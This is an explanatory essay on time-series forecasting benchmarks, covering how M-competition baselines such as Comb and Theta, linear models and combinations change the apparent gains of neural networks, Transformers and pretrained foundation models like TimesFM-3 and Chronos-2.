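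FFORMA beat Comb by 6.7% in M4, which is good evidence that unequal weights can do better than equal ones. But FFORMA also averaged more methods than Comb, and more varied ones, so the lead doesn't measure the value of the weights alone.

### A median of four methods

The sixth-placed entry in M4 shows better how much the weights matter, because it didn't estimate any. In *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models*, Petropoulos and Svetunkov (2020) took the median of the forecasts from ETS, Auto-ARIMA, the dynamic optimised version of Theta, and complex exponential smoothing, which can move between a flat level and a trend, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose one.

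The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two. If the forecasts are 98, 104, 106 and 130, the median is 105 and the mean is 109.5. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are, so one method can fail badly without making the combined forecast much worse.

The table shows how much higher the sMAPE of each method, and of their mean, was than that of the median.

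| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly | Daily | Hourly | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised Theta | 0.1% | 3.0% | 3.6% | 14.6% | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.6% |
| Auto-ARIMA | 11.0% | 6.5% | 4.6% | 0.7% | 7.1% | 4.3% | 6.7% |
| ETS | 12.3% | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| Complex smoothing | 10.8% | 8.0% | 6.7% | 21.4% | 2.1% | 124.2% | 8.5% |
| Mean of the four | 0.9% | 0.7% | −0.3% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 16.0% | 0.3% |

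The median beat every member on every type of series by this measure. By MASE, it was less accurate than Theta on yearly series (by 0.2%) and Auto-ARIMA on hourly series (by 3.9%). The best single method varies with the type of series, so a forecaster who chose one method for everything would have done worse. On yearly series, though, the optimised Theta by itself was practically as accurate as the median.

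Taking the median instead of the mean made little difference except on hourly series, where complex smoothing failed badly. Wang and colleagues cite one study that favoured the mean, two that favoured the median and one that found no significant difference.

Petropoulos and Svetunkov's entry had an OWA of 0.848, 5.6% lower than Comb's and about 1% higher than FFORMA's. Most of FFORMA's improvement over Comb was therefore possible without learning any weights, but the choice of methods to combine matters a great deal. Two of the four methods in the entry search automatically through a family of models, and the combination took between 1.9 and 4.5 seconds per monthly series on a laptop, whereas Theta takes a few milliseconds.

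Later work on FFORMA also suggests that the choice of methods matters. Ankile and Krange (2022), in *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation*, beat FFORMA on the M4 data with a combination that learned its own features and used a more diverse set of methods. They developed it after the organisers had published the actual values, so the comparison is less strict than M4 was. They also changed the features and the methods together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the gain.

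## Why do organisers keep the same baselines?

M4 had ten benchmarks, but its organisers chose Comb as the standard for judging entries. *The M4 Competition* explains that Comb is easy to compute, intuitive and robust, and usually more accurate than the three methods it averages. Theta had beaten Comb in M3, so accuracy alone would have favoured Theta.

The organisers also published the benchmark code before the M4 competition. An entrant could hold back the last 18 months of each monthly series, run Comb on the rest, and check whether a new method forecast those months more accurately before submitting it. Makridakis and colleagues later advised all organisers to specify their benchmarks fully, so that entrants have a valid starting point and others can reproduce the results.

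Published code also specifies exactly how each benchmark is calculated. Without it, entrants might write a slightly less accurate version of Comb, beat it, and mistake a coding difference for progress. Publishing the code early stops organisers from switching to a weaker benchmark once they have seen the entries.

### What a fixed yardstick can measure

Errors from two competitions aren't directly comparable, because one set of series may be harder to forecast than the other. Running the same benchmarks on both sets provides a common reference. The M4 organisers found a correlation of 0.95 between the benchmarks' ranks on the M3 and M4 data. They concluded that the field had advanced, because the winner's sMAPE was about 4% below Comb's in M3 and 9.4% below it in M4.

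The correlation shows that the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but it doesn't measure the gaps in accuracy between them. Among eight methods, for example, swapping two pairs of neighbours in the ranking gives a rank correlation of 0.95, whatever the size of those gaps. A comparison with Naive2 shows that the gaps did change.

| Reduction in average sMAPE | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner compared with Comb | 4% | 9% |
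| Comb compared with Naive2 | 13% | 7% |
| Winner compared with Naive2 | 16% | 16% |

The winner's margin over Naive2 was the same in both competitions. Its margin over Comb doubled because Comb's lead over Naive2 shrank by almost half. By MASE, the winner's margin over Naive2 did grow, but only from about 17% to about 20%. The averages also cover different mixes of data, and monthly series carry more weight in the M3 average.

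Makridakis and colleagues make the advance look larger in their conclusions on M4. They compare the best method of 2018, which improved on Naive2 by 19.3%, with one of the disappointing methods of the 1979 study, Box-Jenkins, which was 1.4% less accurate than Naive2. They also write that Theta was 2.46% more accurate than Naive2 in M3, but the difference was 2.46 percentage points, which is 16% of Naive2's error, as shown in the table.

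### What else could widen the margin?

Makridakis and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to a new generation of full-time forecasters, followed by machine learning and faster computers. Some of these causes reflect the effort that went into M4 more than better methods. One participant told them about a huge electricity bill from running five home computers almost constantly for four and a half months. A retailer with a few hours each night to forecast 100,000 products can't do the same.

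The larger dataset also helped methods that learn across series. M3 had 645 yearly series and M4 had 23,000, so an M4 entrant could train a model that would have had too little data in M3. A forecaster with 50 series can't get the resulting gain in accuracy.

Some M4 methods may have used information from the future. M4's series cover different, undisclosed periods. If one series ends in 2008 and another in 2015, a model trained on both may learn from the second how the recession affected the first. Castle and colleagues warn that methods using the whole database can do this inadvertently. Forecasters couldn't do it in practice, because all their series would end in the present. Petropoulos and Svetunkov's median of four methods avoids this problem because it forecasts each series separately, and its OWA was still 5.6% below Comb's, so leaked information can't explain the whole improvement.

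The best way to check whether methods improved is to run a newer one on the old data. FFORMA, the runner-up in M4, has an sMAPE of 12.6% on M3, about 7% below Comb's published score. Theta beat Comb by 4% on the same series. This suggests that methods did improve between the two competitions, though by less than the rise from 4% to 9.4% implies. Smyl's hybrid might show a larger gain than FFORMA, but FFORMA's developers had the advantage that M3's actual values were already public.

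A larger competition doesn't remove all the uncertainty either. Castle and colleagues tracked one-year-ahead errors as they moved the forecast origin through the yearly data. The errors varied about as much in M4 as in M3, even though M4 has far more series, and the methods' rankings changed from one origin to the next. Shared events such as recessions could explain this, because adding more series doesn't average them out.

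### A condition for publication

Old baselines also set a standard for researchers who never enter a competition. Hyndman, a former editor-in-chief of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, remarks in *M4 Forecasting Competition* that a new method is difficult to publish in the journal unless it is competitive with the original M3 entries.

Nikolopoulos and colleagues want a stricter rule. They call it "methodologically wrong" to propose a method that beats only the naive forecast, a moving average or ETS. They would require it to match or beat Theta, ARIMA, Damped, ETS and Comb, as well as the mean and median of Theta, ARIMA, ETS and Damped. All of these are free and cheap to run. (Nikolopoulos is one of Theta's inventors, so the rule would also keep his own method in use.)

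Such a rule makes it harder to publish a weak method, but it also encourages researchers to tune their methods to the test. Makridakis and colleagues concede in their editorial on M4 that forecasting methods now tend to overfit the M3 data, and that researchers sometimes choose settings to get the accuracy they want on values they already know. Suppose researchers try 100 variants of Theta that are equally accurate in general, but whose M3 errors vary by chance around 13.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. If the errors vary independently, the best variant will typically have an error of about 12.75%, which looks like a 2% improvement.

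Reusing the same datasets can also lead researchers to discard a good method. *Are forecasting competitions data representative of the reality* points out that a method that does badly on the old datasets is unlikely to receive further attention, even if those datasets are unrepresentative. Hyndman had hoped that M4 would replace the M3 data, which he said researchers had "done to death". With new series, organisers can keep the same baselines without rewarding methods tuned to the old data.

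### Do the baselines suit business data?

Chris Fry and Michael Brundage work on forecasting at Google. Fry and Brundage (2019), in *The M4 forecasting competition*, praise M4 but list five ways in which forecasting in companies differs from it:

- Companies often need daily, hourly or even five-minute forecasts, while nearly all of M4's series were yearly, quarterly or monthly.
- Business series often form hierarchies, such as products within stores within regions.
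- Forecasters usually know more than the past values of a series. For searches on Google, the words in the query may be more informative than the history.
- The upper end of the range can matter more than the point forecast. Google builds data centre capacity for the 95th percentile of demand or higher.
- Real data are messy. Some series are almost all zeros, and some new products have no history at all.

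Fry and Brundage also compared M4 with the 145,000 Wikipedia series from the Kaggle contest, using spectral entropy. This measure is low when a few regular cycles or a smooth trend account for most of a series' movement, and high when the series resembles random noise. The Wikipedia series had much higher entropy and weaker seasonality. They suggest that this may be why statistical methods did better in M4 and machine learning did better on Kaggle. If so, beating Comb on M4 is weak evidence that a method will forecast web traffic well. Comb also can't forecast a new product.

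Nikolopoulos and colleagues add that the competitions had left out intermittent demand for 40 years, although about 60% of the items in a typical warehouse follow this pattern.

In their editorial, Makridakis and colleagues reply that no competition can fully represent reality. They compare competitions to laboratory experiments, which can show what affects accuracy without reproducing everything a business faces. This is a fair defence of M4 as an experiment, but it doesn't make M4's baselines suitable for other data. One study treats M4 as representative of the real world and finds that earlier datasets deviate from it, but this conclusion depends on the assumption that Fry and Brundage dispute.

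The organisers replied more convincingly with M5, which had most of the features that Fry and Brundage had asked for. Fry then co-wrote the 2021 advice on designing competitions with Makridakis. It recommends choosing benchmarks to fit the task: Croston's method for inventories, a random walk for a stock market index, and regression or decision trees where outside information is available.

### Better baselines at little cost

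Castle, Doornik and Hendry accept simple baselines but show that M4's could easily have been stronger. Their first change is to take logarithms before running Theta. The standard benchmarks use the raw values, so they halve a trend measured in units per year, whereas Theta on logarithms halves a growth rate.

Suppose a series has grown by 5% a year for 20 years and now stands at 100. It has risen by an average of 3.1 units a year, and adding half of that each year for six years gives a forecast of 109. Growing the series at half its past rate, 2.5% a year, gives 116. If growth continues at 5%, the actual value will be 134, so both forecasts are too low, but the second is closer.

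Castle and colleagues take logarithms of a series unless its growth rates, rescaled to the level of the series, are clearly more variable than its changes in the original units. Under this rule, they take logarithms of about 97% of M4's yearly series and 98% of its quarterly and monthly ones.

Their second baseline, THIMA (trend-halved integrated moving average), is even simpler than Theta.

1. Calculate the average change per period and subtract half of it from every change.
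2. Fit a first-order moving-average model to the results, which gives one coefficient, f.
3. Forecast h periods ahead with

ŷ at T + h = last value + h × (half the average change) + f × (last error)

If the last value is 104, the average change is 4, f is −0.5 and the last error is 6, the forecast for three periods ahead is 104 + 6 − 3 = 107. The final term partly reverses the last error, much as SES does. The average change depends only on the first and last observations, so an unusual value at either end distorts the trend.

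The table gives average sMAPEs on M3. The versions ending in "log" apply the rule for taking logarithms.

| M3 series | Theta | Theta.log | THIMA.log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 16.72% | 16.00% | 16.10% |
| Quarterly | 9.24% | 9.15% | 9.19% |
| Monthly | 13.91% | 13.57% | 13.75% |

Most of the gain is in the yearly data. The ranking of the two new baselines is uncertain, because THIMA.log becomes the better one on yearly and quarterly data if the last observation of each series is left out.

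THIMA.log, a method with one moving-average coefficient, has an OWA of 0.865 on M4, 3.7% below Comb's. Seventeen submissions matched or beat Comb, but only nine matched or beat THIMA.log, which supports the charge that a familiar baseline can make new methods look better than they are. However, Castle and colleagues developed THIMA.log after the competition and chose the setting in its logarithm rule partly by its forecasting performance, so its score isn't as strict a test as Comb's. It also does badly on hourly data, with an sMAPE of 18.4%, compared with 8.9% for Card, their M4 entry.

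In simulations, THIMA.log's advantage over Theta came from lasting growth. On artificial yearly series with such growth, Castle and colleagues found an sMAPE of 14.4% for THIMA.log and 16.6% for Theta. When they changed the series so that shocks faded by a tenth each year, both methods had an sMAPE of about 12.6%.

Climate Econometrics' *Card forecasts for M4* (2019) also proposes Card as a benchmark. Card averages the forecasts from a damped average growth rate and a simple autoregressive model. It then fits a slightly richer model to the history and these averaged forecasts together, as if both were real data, and uses the fitted values as the final forecasts. Cardt, a later version that adds THIMA.log to the average, has an OWA of 0.849 on M4.

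### Keeping the old and adding the new

Organisers can add stronger baselines without dropping the old ones. In M4, Auto-ARIMA's OWA was within 1% of Theta's and Comb's, and several successful combinations included it. Without its separate score, readers couldn't tell how much those combinations improved on it. Michael Gilliland of SAS, whom Makridakis and colleagues cite in their conclusions on M4, nevertheless thought it was time to retire ARIMA.

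The next table shows how far the M4 winner's OWA of 0.821 was below that of several possible yardsticks.

| Yardstick | OWA | Winner's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Naive2 | 1.000 | 17.9% |
| Comb | 0.898 | 8.6% |
| THIMA.log | 0.865 | 5.1% |
| Cardt | 0.849 | 3.3% |
| Median of four methods | 0.848 | 3.2% |

The leads over Naive2 and Comb allow comparisons with earlier competitions, while the lower rows show how much the winner improved on simpler methods. Organisers can report both with some extra computing. Makridakis and colleagues recommend this mix of traditional and state-of-the-art benchmarks in their 2021 advice, and note that regular updates also make it harder for overfitted methods to look good.

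The M5 organisers partly followed this approach by running old benchmarks, such as SES, alongside machine learning methods. But they left out Comb, so the M5 winner's 22.4% lead over exponential smoothing can't be compared directly with the M4 winner's lead over Comb. Running Comb on M5's total sales and other regular series would have allowed a partial comparison, though the change in error measure would still have complicated it.

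## How does the choice of baseline change the verdict on a new method?

The size of a new method's lead depends as much on the baseline as on the method. N-BEATS, a neural network that Boris Oreshkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, is 20% more accurate than Naive2 on the M3 data but only 3% more accurate than a newer version of Theta.

### One network against eight baselines

N-BEATS is a chain of small networks called blocks. Each block receives a window of recent values, reconstructs whatever pattern it detects there, and forecasts how that pattern will continue. The program subtracts the reconstruction from the window and passes the remainder to the next block. One block might detect a steady rise, for example, and a later one a dip every third month. The final forecast is the sum of the blocks' forecasts. The published scores come from combining many such networks.

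*Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022) lists an average sMAPE of 12.37% for N-BEATS on all 3,003 M3 series, alongside the scores of older methods. The researchers recalculated the errors of the original M3 entries with their own formula, so their scores for those entries differ slightly from the ones published in 2000.

| Baseline | sMAPE | Lead of N-BEATS |
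|---|---|---|
| Naive2 | 15.46% | 20% |
| Automatic Box-Jenkins (M3 entry) | 13.99% | 12% |
| Comb | 13.51% | 8% |
| ETS | 13.34% | 7% |
| Theta (M3 entry) | 13.05% | 5% |
| Median of ETS and Auto-ARIMA | 13.04% | 5% |
| Optimised Theta, updated regression line | 12.90% | 4% |
| Theta with an exponential trend | 12.71% | 3% |

All eight percentages are correct, but reporting only the first would be misleading. N-BEATS improves on Naive2 by 3.09 percentage points. Comb achieves 1.95 of those points, and Theta with an exponential trend achieves 2.75.

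The leads of 3% and 4% also come from the fairest comparisons, because the two newer versions of Theta, like N-BEATS, appeared after M3's actual values were public.

The strongest baseline varies with the type of series. On yearly data, N-BEATS and the optimised Theta nearly tie, with errors of 15.93% and 15.94%, while the original Theta entry's error is 6% higher than that of N-BEATS. On quarterly data, the original entry comes closer to N-BEATS than the optimised version does, with an error 1.3% higher.

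### The same 1,045 series in 2010, 2018 and 2022

Three studies of the same monthly M3 series reached different conclusions about machine learning, largely because they used different baselines. Ahmed and colleagues (2010) compared eight machine learning methods on the 1,045 series with more than 80 observations. They found significant differences in accuracy between the methods but included no statistical methods, so readers couldn't tell whether even the best machine learning method was worth using.

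Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) added eight statistical methods and two more neural networks. For forecasts one month ahead, the best machine learning method, a Bayesian neural network, beat Naive2 and lost to every other statistical method. Over the full 18 months, the best machine learning method again beat only Naive2 on sMAPE, though on MASE it also beat SES and Holt.

Critics replied that the study had left out deep learning (neural networks with many layers). Its machine learning methods had also learned from only one series at a time. The 2022 study therefore tested four types of network from GluonTS, a toolkit developed by Amazon, which also supported the study. They were DeepAR, which processes a series step by step; a plain feed-forward network; a Transformer, the type of network behind language models; and WaveNet, originally designed to generate audio. Makridakis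 and colleagues trained 50 networks of each type on all the series together, then took the median of the 200 forecasts. Their main baseline was the median of the ETS and Auto-ARIMA forecasts, which equals the mean because there are only two.

| Method | sMAPE | MASE | Computing time (minutes) | Ensemble's lead in sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive2 | 12.71% | 1.05 | 1 | 18% |
| Bayesian neural network | 12.09% | 0.93 | 47 | 14% |
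| Auto-ARIMA | 11.98% | 0.91 | 44 | 13% |
| DeepAR (50 networks) | 11.25% | 0.93 | 9,064 | 7% |
| ETS | 11.17% | 0.90 | 34 | 7% |
| Median of ETS and Auto-ARIMA | 10.97% | 0.88 | 78 | 5% |
| Ensemble of 200 networks | 10.41% | 0.86 | 20,680 | |

The ensemble beat the median of ETS and Auto-ARIMA by 5.1% in sMAPE and 2.3% in MASE. If the study had included only machine learning methods, as in 2010, readers might have compared the ensemble with the Bayesian network and seen a 14% lead. None of the four types of network beat ETS on either measure, even though each score came from the median of 50 networks.

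The average also hides the ensemble's weaker results at short horizons. One month ahead, its sMAPE was 8.55%, compared with 7.91% for the statistical median. The ensemble was also slightly worse at two and three months but better from the fourth month on, and at 18 months its error was 8.4% lower.

Makridakis and colleagues attribute this pattern to what each method minimises. ETS and Auto-ARIMA choose their parameters to minimise one-step errors, while the networks learn to forecast all 18 months at once. To test this, they fitted Holt smoothing both ways. The version fitted to one-step errors was more accurate at short horizons, and the version fitted to the average error over 18 months was more accurate at long ones. Part of the networks' advantage may therefore come from the fitting criterion, which a classical method can also adopt. The study didn't include such a version of ETS or Auto-ARIMA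 as a baseline.

The ensemble took 20,680 minutes, or about 14 days, compared with 78 minutes for the two statistical methods. Choosing the networks' settings took another 7,289 hours. About 75 networks would have been nearly as accurate as 200, but would still have taken about five days.

On all 3,003 M3 series, the ensemble's sMAPE was 12.27%, which is 5.9% lower than the statistical median's 13.04%. The ensemble was also at least as accurate at every horizon. It combined four types of network, while the statistical median combined only two methods, so Makridakis and colleagues also tested every pair of network types. The pairs beat the statistical median by 0.4% to 6.1%, so the larger number of types doesn't explain the lead. But Theta with an exponential trend is a stronger classical baseline, and against it the ensemble's lead falls from 5.9% to 3.5%.

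### A linear model against Transformers

Transformers calculate how relevant each element of a sequence is to every other element. Since 2019, researchers have adapted them to long-horizon forecasting, often of hourly data up to 720 steps ahead, and reported large gains over older methods. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) noticed that the older methods in these comparisons all forecast one step at a time, using each forecast as data for the next.

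Small errors can grow when a model feeds each forecast back in to produce the next. Suppose a series is 100 above its mean and closes 1% of the remaining gap each hour, but the model estimates 2%. After one hour, the forecast gap is 98 and the true gap is 99. After 96 hours, the forecast gap is 14 and the true gap is 38. The Transformers avoid this feedback by forecasting all the steps directly.

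To find out whether the direct approach explained the gains, Zeng and colleagues applied it to about the simplest model possible. Each forecast is a weighted sum of past values:

ŷ at T + k = w₁ × (latest value) + w₂ × (value before it) + … + w_L × (oldest value in the window)

Each forecast step k has its own weights, which all the series in a dataset share. With a window of 336 past values and a horizon of 96 steps, the model has 336 × 96 = 32,256 weights. One variant subtracts the latest value from every value in the window, then adds it back to the forecast. For example, a window of 90, 95, 100 becomes −10, −5, 0, and weights of −0.2, −0.4 and 0 give a forecast of 100 + 2 + 2 = 104. Another variant splits the window into a moving average and a remainder, each with its own weights.

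Zeng and colleagues compared these linear models with five Transformers on nine datasets. The linear models' squared errors were usually 20% to 50% lower than the best Transformer's. The table shows mean squared errors for forecasts over 96 steps.

| Dataset | Naive forecast | Best Transformer | Best linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily exchange rates | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.081 |
| Hourly electricity use | 1.588 | 0.193 | 0.140 |
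| Hourly road traffic | 2.723 | 0.587 | 0.410 |
| Weather, every 10 minutes | 0.259 | 0.217 | 0.176 |
| Hourly readings from electrical transformers | 1.295 | 0.376 | 0.374 |

On exchange rates, the naive forecast beat every Transformer, and the linear model only tied with it. On electricity and traffic, the naive forecast was useless because it ignores the daily cycle. A seasonal naive forecast would have been a more informative baseline there.

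Further experiments suggested why the Transformers did badly. Zeng and colleagues gradually simplified one of them, Informer, until only a linear layer was left. Its error on exchange rates over 96 days fell from 0.847 to 0.084. They also shuffled the past values given to the models. On exchange rates, this raised the linear model's error by 27% on average but hardly changed the Transformers' errors, so those models made little use of the order of the values. On hourly readings from electrical transformers, however, shuffling raised the error of the best Transformer model, FEDformer, by 73%.

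The comparison was also flawed because the linear models received 336 past values and the Transformers only 96. For hourly data, 336 values cover two weeks and 96 cover four days, so only the linear models could see the same hour one week earlier. Zeng and colleagues defended the choice by saying that longer windows didn't help the Transformers. But in their own results, the window length mattered for hourly readings from electrical transformers. With 96 past values, the plain linear model had an error of 0.400 when forecasting 96 hours ahead, compared with FEDformer's 0.376, and it also lost at the three longer horizons. On exchange rates, it still won easily with the shorter window.

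### What later work answered

The main reply came from Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*. Their model, PatchTST, is also a Transformer, but it processes patches of 16 consecutive values instead of single values. A new patch starts every eight values, so a window of 336 becomes 42 patches. Like the linear models, PatchTST forecasts each series from that series' own past. It uses the same weights for every series.

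Nie and colleagues took more care over their baselines, running three of the older Transformers with six different window lengths and reporting the best result for each. PatchTST generally beat the linear model too, especially on the larger datasets. On road traffic, with 336 past values for every model, the errors over 96 hours were 0.597 for FEDformer, 0.410 for the linear model and 0.367 for PatchTST. PatchTST's error was therefore 39% lower than FEDformer's but only 10% lower than the linear model's.

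In the same experiment, the window length alone decided whether the new Transformer without patches lost to the linear model or beat it. Its error was 0.518 with 96 past values and 0.397 with 336. For this reason, *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (Abdelmalak, 2025) criticises the common practice of comparing methods at a fixed window of 96.

PatchTST showed that Transformers can forecast well over long horizons. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) likewise interprets the linear models' success as a sign that researchers had not yet made full use of Transformers. But the eight datasets in the PatchTST study didn't include exchange rates, where older Transformers had failed to beat the naive forecast, so the study didn't show whether PatchTST could.

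*Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) found that linear models struggle with series that have no regular cycle, and with datasets whose series have cycles of different lengths. If one series repeats every 24 hours and another every 30, a single set of weights can't simply copy the value from one cycle earlier for both. The paper also found that a linear mapping from past to future was critical to the accuracy of several newer, more complicated models.

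Claims of small improvements since then deserve caution. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026), in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, trained about 5,000 networks to compare eight leading models on 14 datasets. Slight changes to the experimental setup or the error measure undermined the belief that each new model advances the state of the art. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) warns that when researchers keep reporting average errors on the same few datasets, lower scores can replace better forecasting as the goal.

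### How a comparison can mislead

Hewamalage and colleagues collected similar problems from papers in journals and at leading machine learning conferences. One example is Autoformer, another of the five Transformers that Zeng and colleagues tested. Its developers forecast exchange rates up to 720 days ahead and reported better results than rival networks, but included no naive forecast. When Hewamalage and colleagues added one, its mean squared error was 60% lower than Autoformer's published error at 96 days and 44% lower at 720 days. They list eight later papers that used the same data and also left out the naive forecast, an omission that can spread when researchers copy an earlier paper's setup to keep results comparable.

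A paper can also include a baseline but configure it badly. The paper that introduced Informer won an award at a major AI conference in 2021. It compared Informer with a non-seasonal ARIMA model on hourly data with daily and yearly cycles. Hewamalage and colleagues ran a suitable alternative, which models each cycle as a sum of sine and cosine waves and the remainder with ARIMA. The table shows mean squared errors at the longest horizons.

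| Data and horizon | Non-seasonal ARIMA | Informer, better version | ARIMA with seasonal waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer readings, 720 hours | 0.659 | 0.257 | 0.140 |
| Electricity use, 960 hours | 1.370 | 0.582 | 0.433 |

Informer's error was less than half that of the first ARIMA model, but well above that of the second.

Even a correctly configured baseline may not suit the data. Comb, for example, is a poor choice for hourly series. In *Forecasting with sktime*, a random forest fitted separately to each hourly M4 series had an OWA of 0.493, which was 67% below Comb's 1.506 but less than 2% below the 0.501 of a linear regression on the same past values. Across all of M4, the forest barely beat Naive2.

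If the new method is an ensemble, the baseline should be one too. Otherwise the comparison mixes the quality of the new models with the benefit of averaging, which any set of reasonably accurate methods can provide. The ensemble of 200 networks led Auto-ARIMA by 13% on the monthly series, but adding ETS to the baseline cut the lead to 5%. The same caution applies to N-BEATS because, as Makridakis and colleagues note, its individual networks were relatively inaccurate and its excellent results came from combining them.

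A favourable error measure can make a useless forecast look impressive. Some papers report R², the share of a series' variance that the forecasts explain. Suppose a share price follows a random walk with daily changes of about 1 and has a standard deviation of 20 over the test period. Repeating yesterday's price gives an R² of about 1 − 1²/20² = 0.9975, although the forecast contains no information about the next change. Charts have the same weakness, because a line one day behind the actual values looks like a close fit.

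Training can also favour one method. Hewamalage and colleagues describe comparisons that use absolute error to score a new method trained to minimise it against rivals trained to minimise squared error. On skewed data, this puts the rivals at a disadvantage because their forecasts estimate the mean, while the median minimises expected absolute error.

The new method may also receive more recent data than the baseline. In one example from Hewamalage and colleagues, a naive forecast made once for the whole test period had a root mean squared error of 37.10. Updating it as new observations arrived cut the error to 31.23. A new method that received such updates could therefore look 16% better than a naive forecast that didn't, even if it was no more accurate when both had the same data. If its training data included the test data, its advantage would be still larger.

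Another common weakness is testing on too few series. One paper in the collection evaluated a neural network on three: a simulated AR(1) series, bitcoin prices and flu cases. It left out the obvious baseline for the first, an AR(1) model. Even with good baselines, three series are weak evidence, because a method that is no better than the baseline will win on all three one time in eight.

Significance tests estimate how likely a lead is to arise by chance. If a new method beats its rival on 55 of 100 independent series, that is weak evidence that it is better, because an equally good method would win at least 55 about 18% of the time. Winning the same share of 10,000 independent series would be almost impossible by chance.

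Retraining a network from different random starting weights is another useful check. A model called FiLM had a reported mean squared error of 0.727 on exchange rates at 720 days, compared with 0.817 for the naive forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues ran the published code in five trials, each an average over several starting points, and got errors between 1.100 and 1.491. These errors varied by much more than FiLM's reported lead, and all were higher than the naive forecast's.

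Significance tests can also be misleading. On a very large dataset, a difference too small to matter in practice can be statistically significant. When a test compares many methods at once, adding several poor ones can widen the margin required for significance, so mediocre methods appear as good as the best.

### A fair minimum set of baselines

Hewamalage and colleagues insist on comparisons with the right baselines, including the simplest ones, such as the naive and seasonal naive forecasts. The failures above suggest that the minimum set of baselines should be slightly larger.

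| Baseline | Why to include it |
|---|---|
| Naive and seasonal naive | To check that the method has any skill at all |
| Theta or Comb | To allow comparison with the M-competitions at almost no cost |
| ETS and Auto-ARIMA, with the correct season length | To test against models that adapt their form to each series |
| The mean or median of several classical methods | To separate the new method's quality from the benefit of averaging |
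| A simple model with the same inputs as the new method | To separate the value of a complex design from that of extra information |

The baseline in the last row depends on the task. For long horizons with plenty of history, it could be the linear model of Zeng and colleagues. If the new method uses prices and promotions, it could be a regression or boosted trees with the same inputs. A method that beats Theta but not this baseline may owe its win over Theta to the additional data. For hourly series with several cycles, the ARIMA model in the third row needs seasonal waves like those in the model that beat Informer.

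The classical methods in this set need little compute compared with most neural networks. ETS and Auto-ARIMA together took 78 minutes on the 1,045 monthly series, and computing the median of their forecasts adds almost no time. On a dataset as large as M4, where Auto-ARIMA alone can take days, researchers could run the slower baselines on a random sample of a few thousand series and score the new method on the same sample.

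All the methods should forecast from the same origins, with the same data available at each origin. Their window lengths can differ, but researchers should tune the baselines' windows as carefully as the new method's, as Nie and colleagues did for the older Transformers. If the new method then beats Naive2 by 20% and the best of the other baselines by 3%, the 3% is the better estimate of what it adds to existing methods.

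## Do pretrained foundation models beat the classical benchmarks?

On leaderboards of mostly hourly, daily and weekly data, the best foundation models have much lower errors than the classical methods. On monthly series, they usually beat Comb and Theta but are about as accurate as an average of several good classical methods.

Smyl's hybrid and the 2022 ensemble of 200 networks were trained on the series they had to forecast. A foundation model is trained once, on a large collection of other series, and then forecasts new ones with its weights unchanged. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting.

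### How TimesFM-3 makes a forecast

Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes a Transformer with 330 million parameters, trained on more than a trillion time points from public datasets, Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and artificial series. The model forecasts a new series in five steps.

1. Rescale the series, so that sales in the tens and sales in the millions look alike to the network.
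2. Cut the history into patches of 32 consecutive values, and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token.
3. Add blank tokens for the periods to be forecast.
4. Pass all the tokens through 20 layers. Some layers combine each patch with earlier patches of the same series, and others combine it with other series at the same dates.
5. Read off nine quantiles for every future period, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and undo the rescaling. The median is the point forecast.

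The network fills in all the blank tokens at once, so it doesn't feed its own forecasts back in as data. If the user supplies known future events, such as planned promotions, the tokens for those events stay visible and can change the forecast.

The network has no step equivalent to estimating α or choosing the orders of an ARIMA model. It also receives no season length, so any yearly cycle has to show in the values themselves. A 96-month history fills three patches, but a 24-month history fills only three quarters of one, and the software pads the rest.

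### The leaderboards

GIFT-Eval and fev-bench are the two main public leaderboards for these models, with 97 and 100 forecasting tasks respectively. Both include Auto-ARIMA, ETS and the seasonal naive forecast as baselines. Jain and Sen report that TimesFM-3 ranks first among pretrained models on both, and on a third benchmark called TIME. They rank models by average position, which reflects how often a model beats the others but not by how much.

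*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) also reports a skill score, which measures how far a method's error is below the seasonal naive forecast's. The score is based on the ratio of the two errors on each task, averaged across tasks with a geometric mean, so halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out. The classical baselines include an automatic version of Theta and a combination that takes the median of four methods' forecasts, which came sixth in M4, but not Comb. The last column of the table is calculated from the skill scores.

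| Method | Skill, point forecasts (MASE) | Skill, quantile forecasts | Chronos-2's lead in MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (Amazon) | 35.5% | 47.3% | |
| TimesFM-2.5 (Google) | 30.2% | 42.2% | 8% |
| Chronos-Bolt (Amazon) | 26.5% | 38.9% | 12% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 23.7% | 23.0% | 15% |
| Median of four classical methods | 16.4% | 20.7% | 23% |
| Auto-ARIMA | 11.6% | 21.3% | 27% |
| Automatic Theta | 11.0% | 5.5% | 28% |
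| ETS | 2.3% | −26.8% | 34% |
| Seasonal naive | 0% | 0% | 36% |

TimesFM-3 came out too late to be included in these figures. *$t_0$* (2026), which introduces another foundation model, reports newer standings. TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2 have the two highest skill scores, and the paper's own model is third with 46.7%.

A 23% lead over the median of four methods is far larger than any recent winner's lead over good classical methods in the M-competitions up to M4. Three features of fev-bench help explain the difference.

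Some tasks come with extra information, such as prices or weather, which Chronos-2 uses and the classical baselines don't. On the 42 tasks where this information changes over time, it raises Chronos-2's quantile skill from 40.9% to 47.0%, which accounts for only part of Chronos-2's lead over the baselines. For the model in *$t_0$*, extra information made forecasts worse on 11 of 30 tasks.

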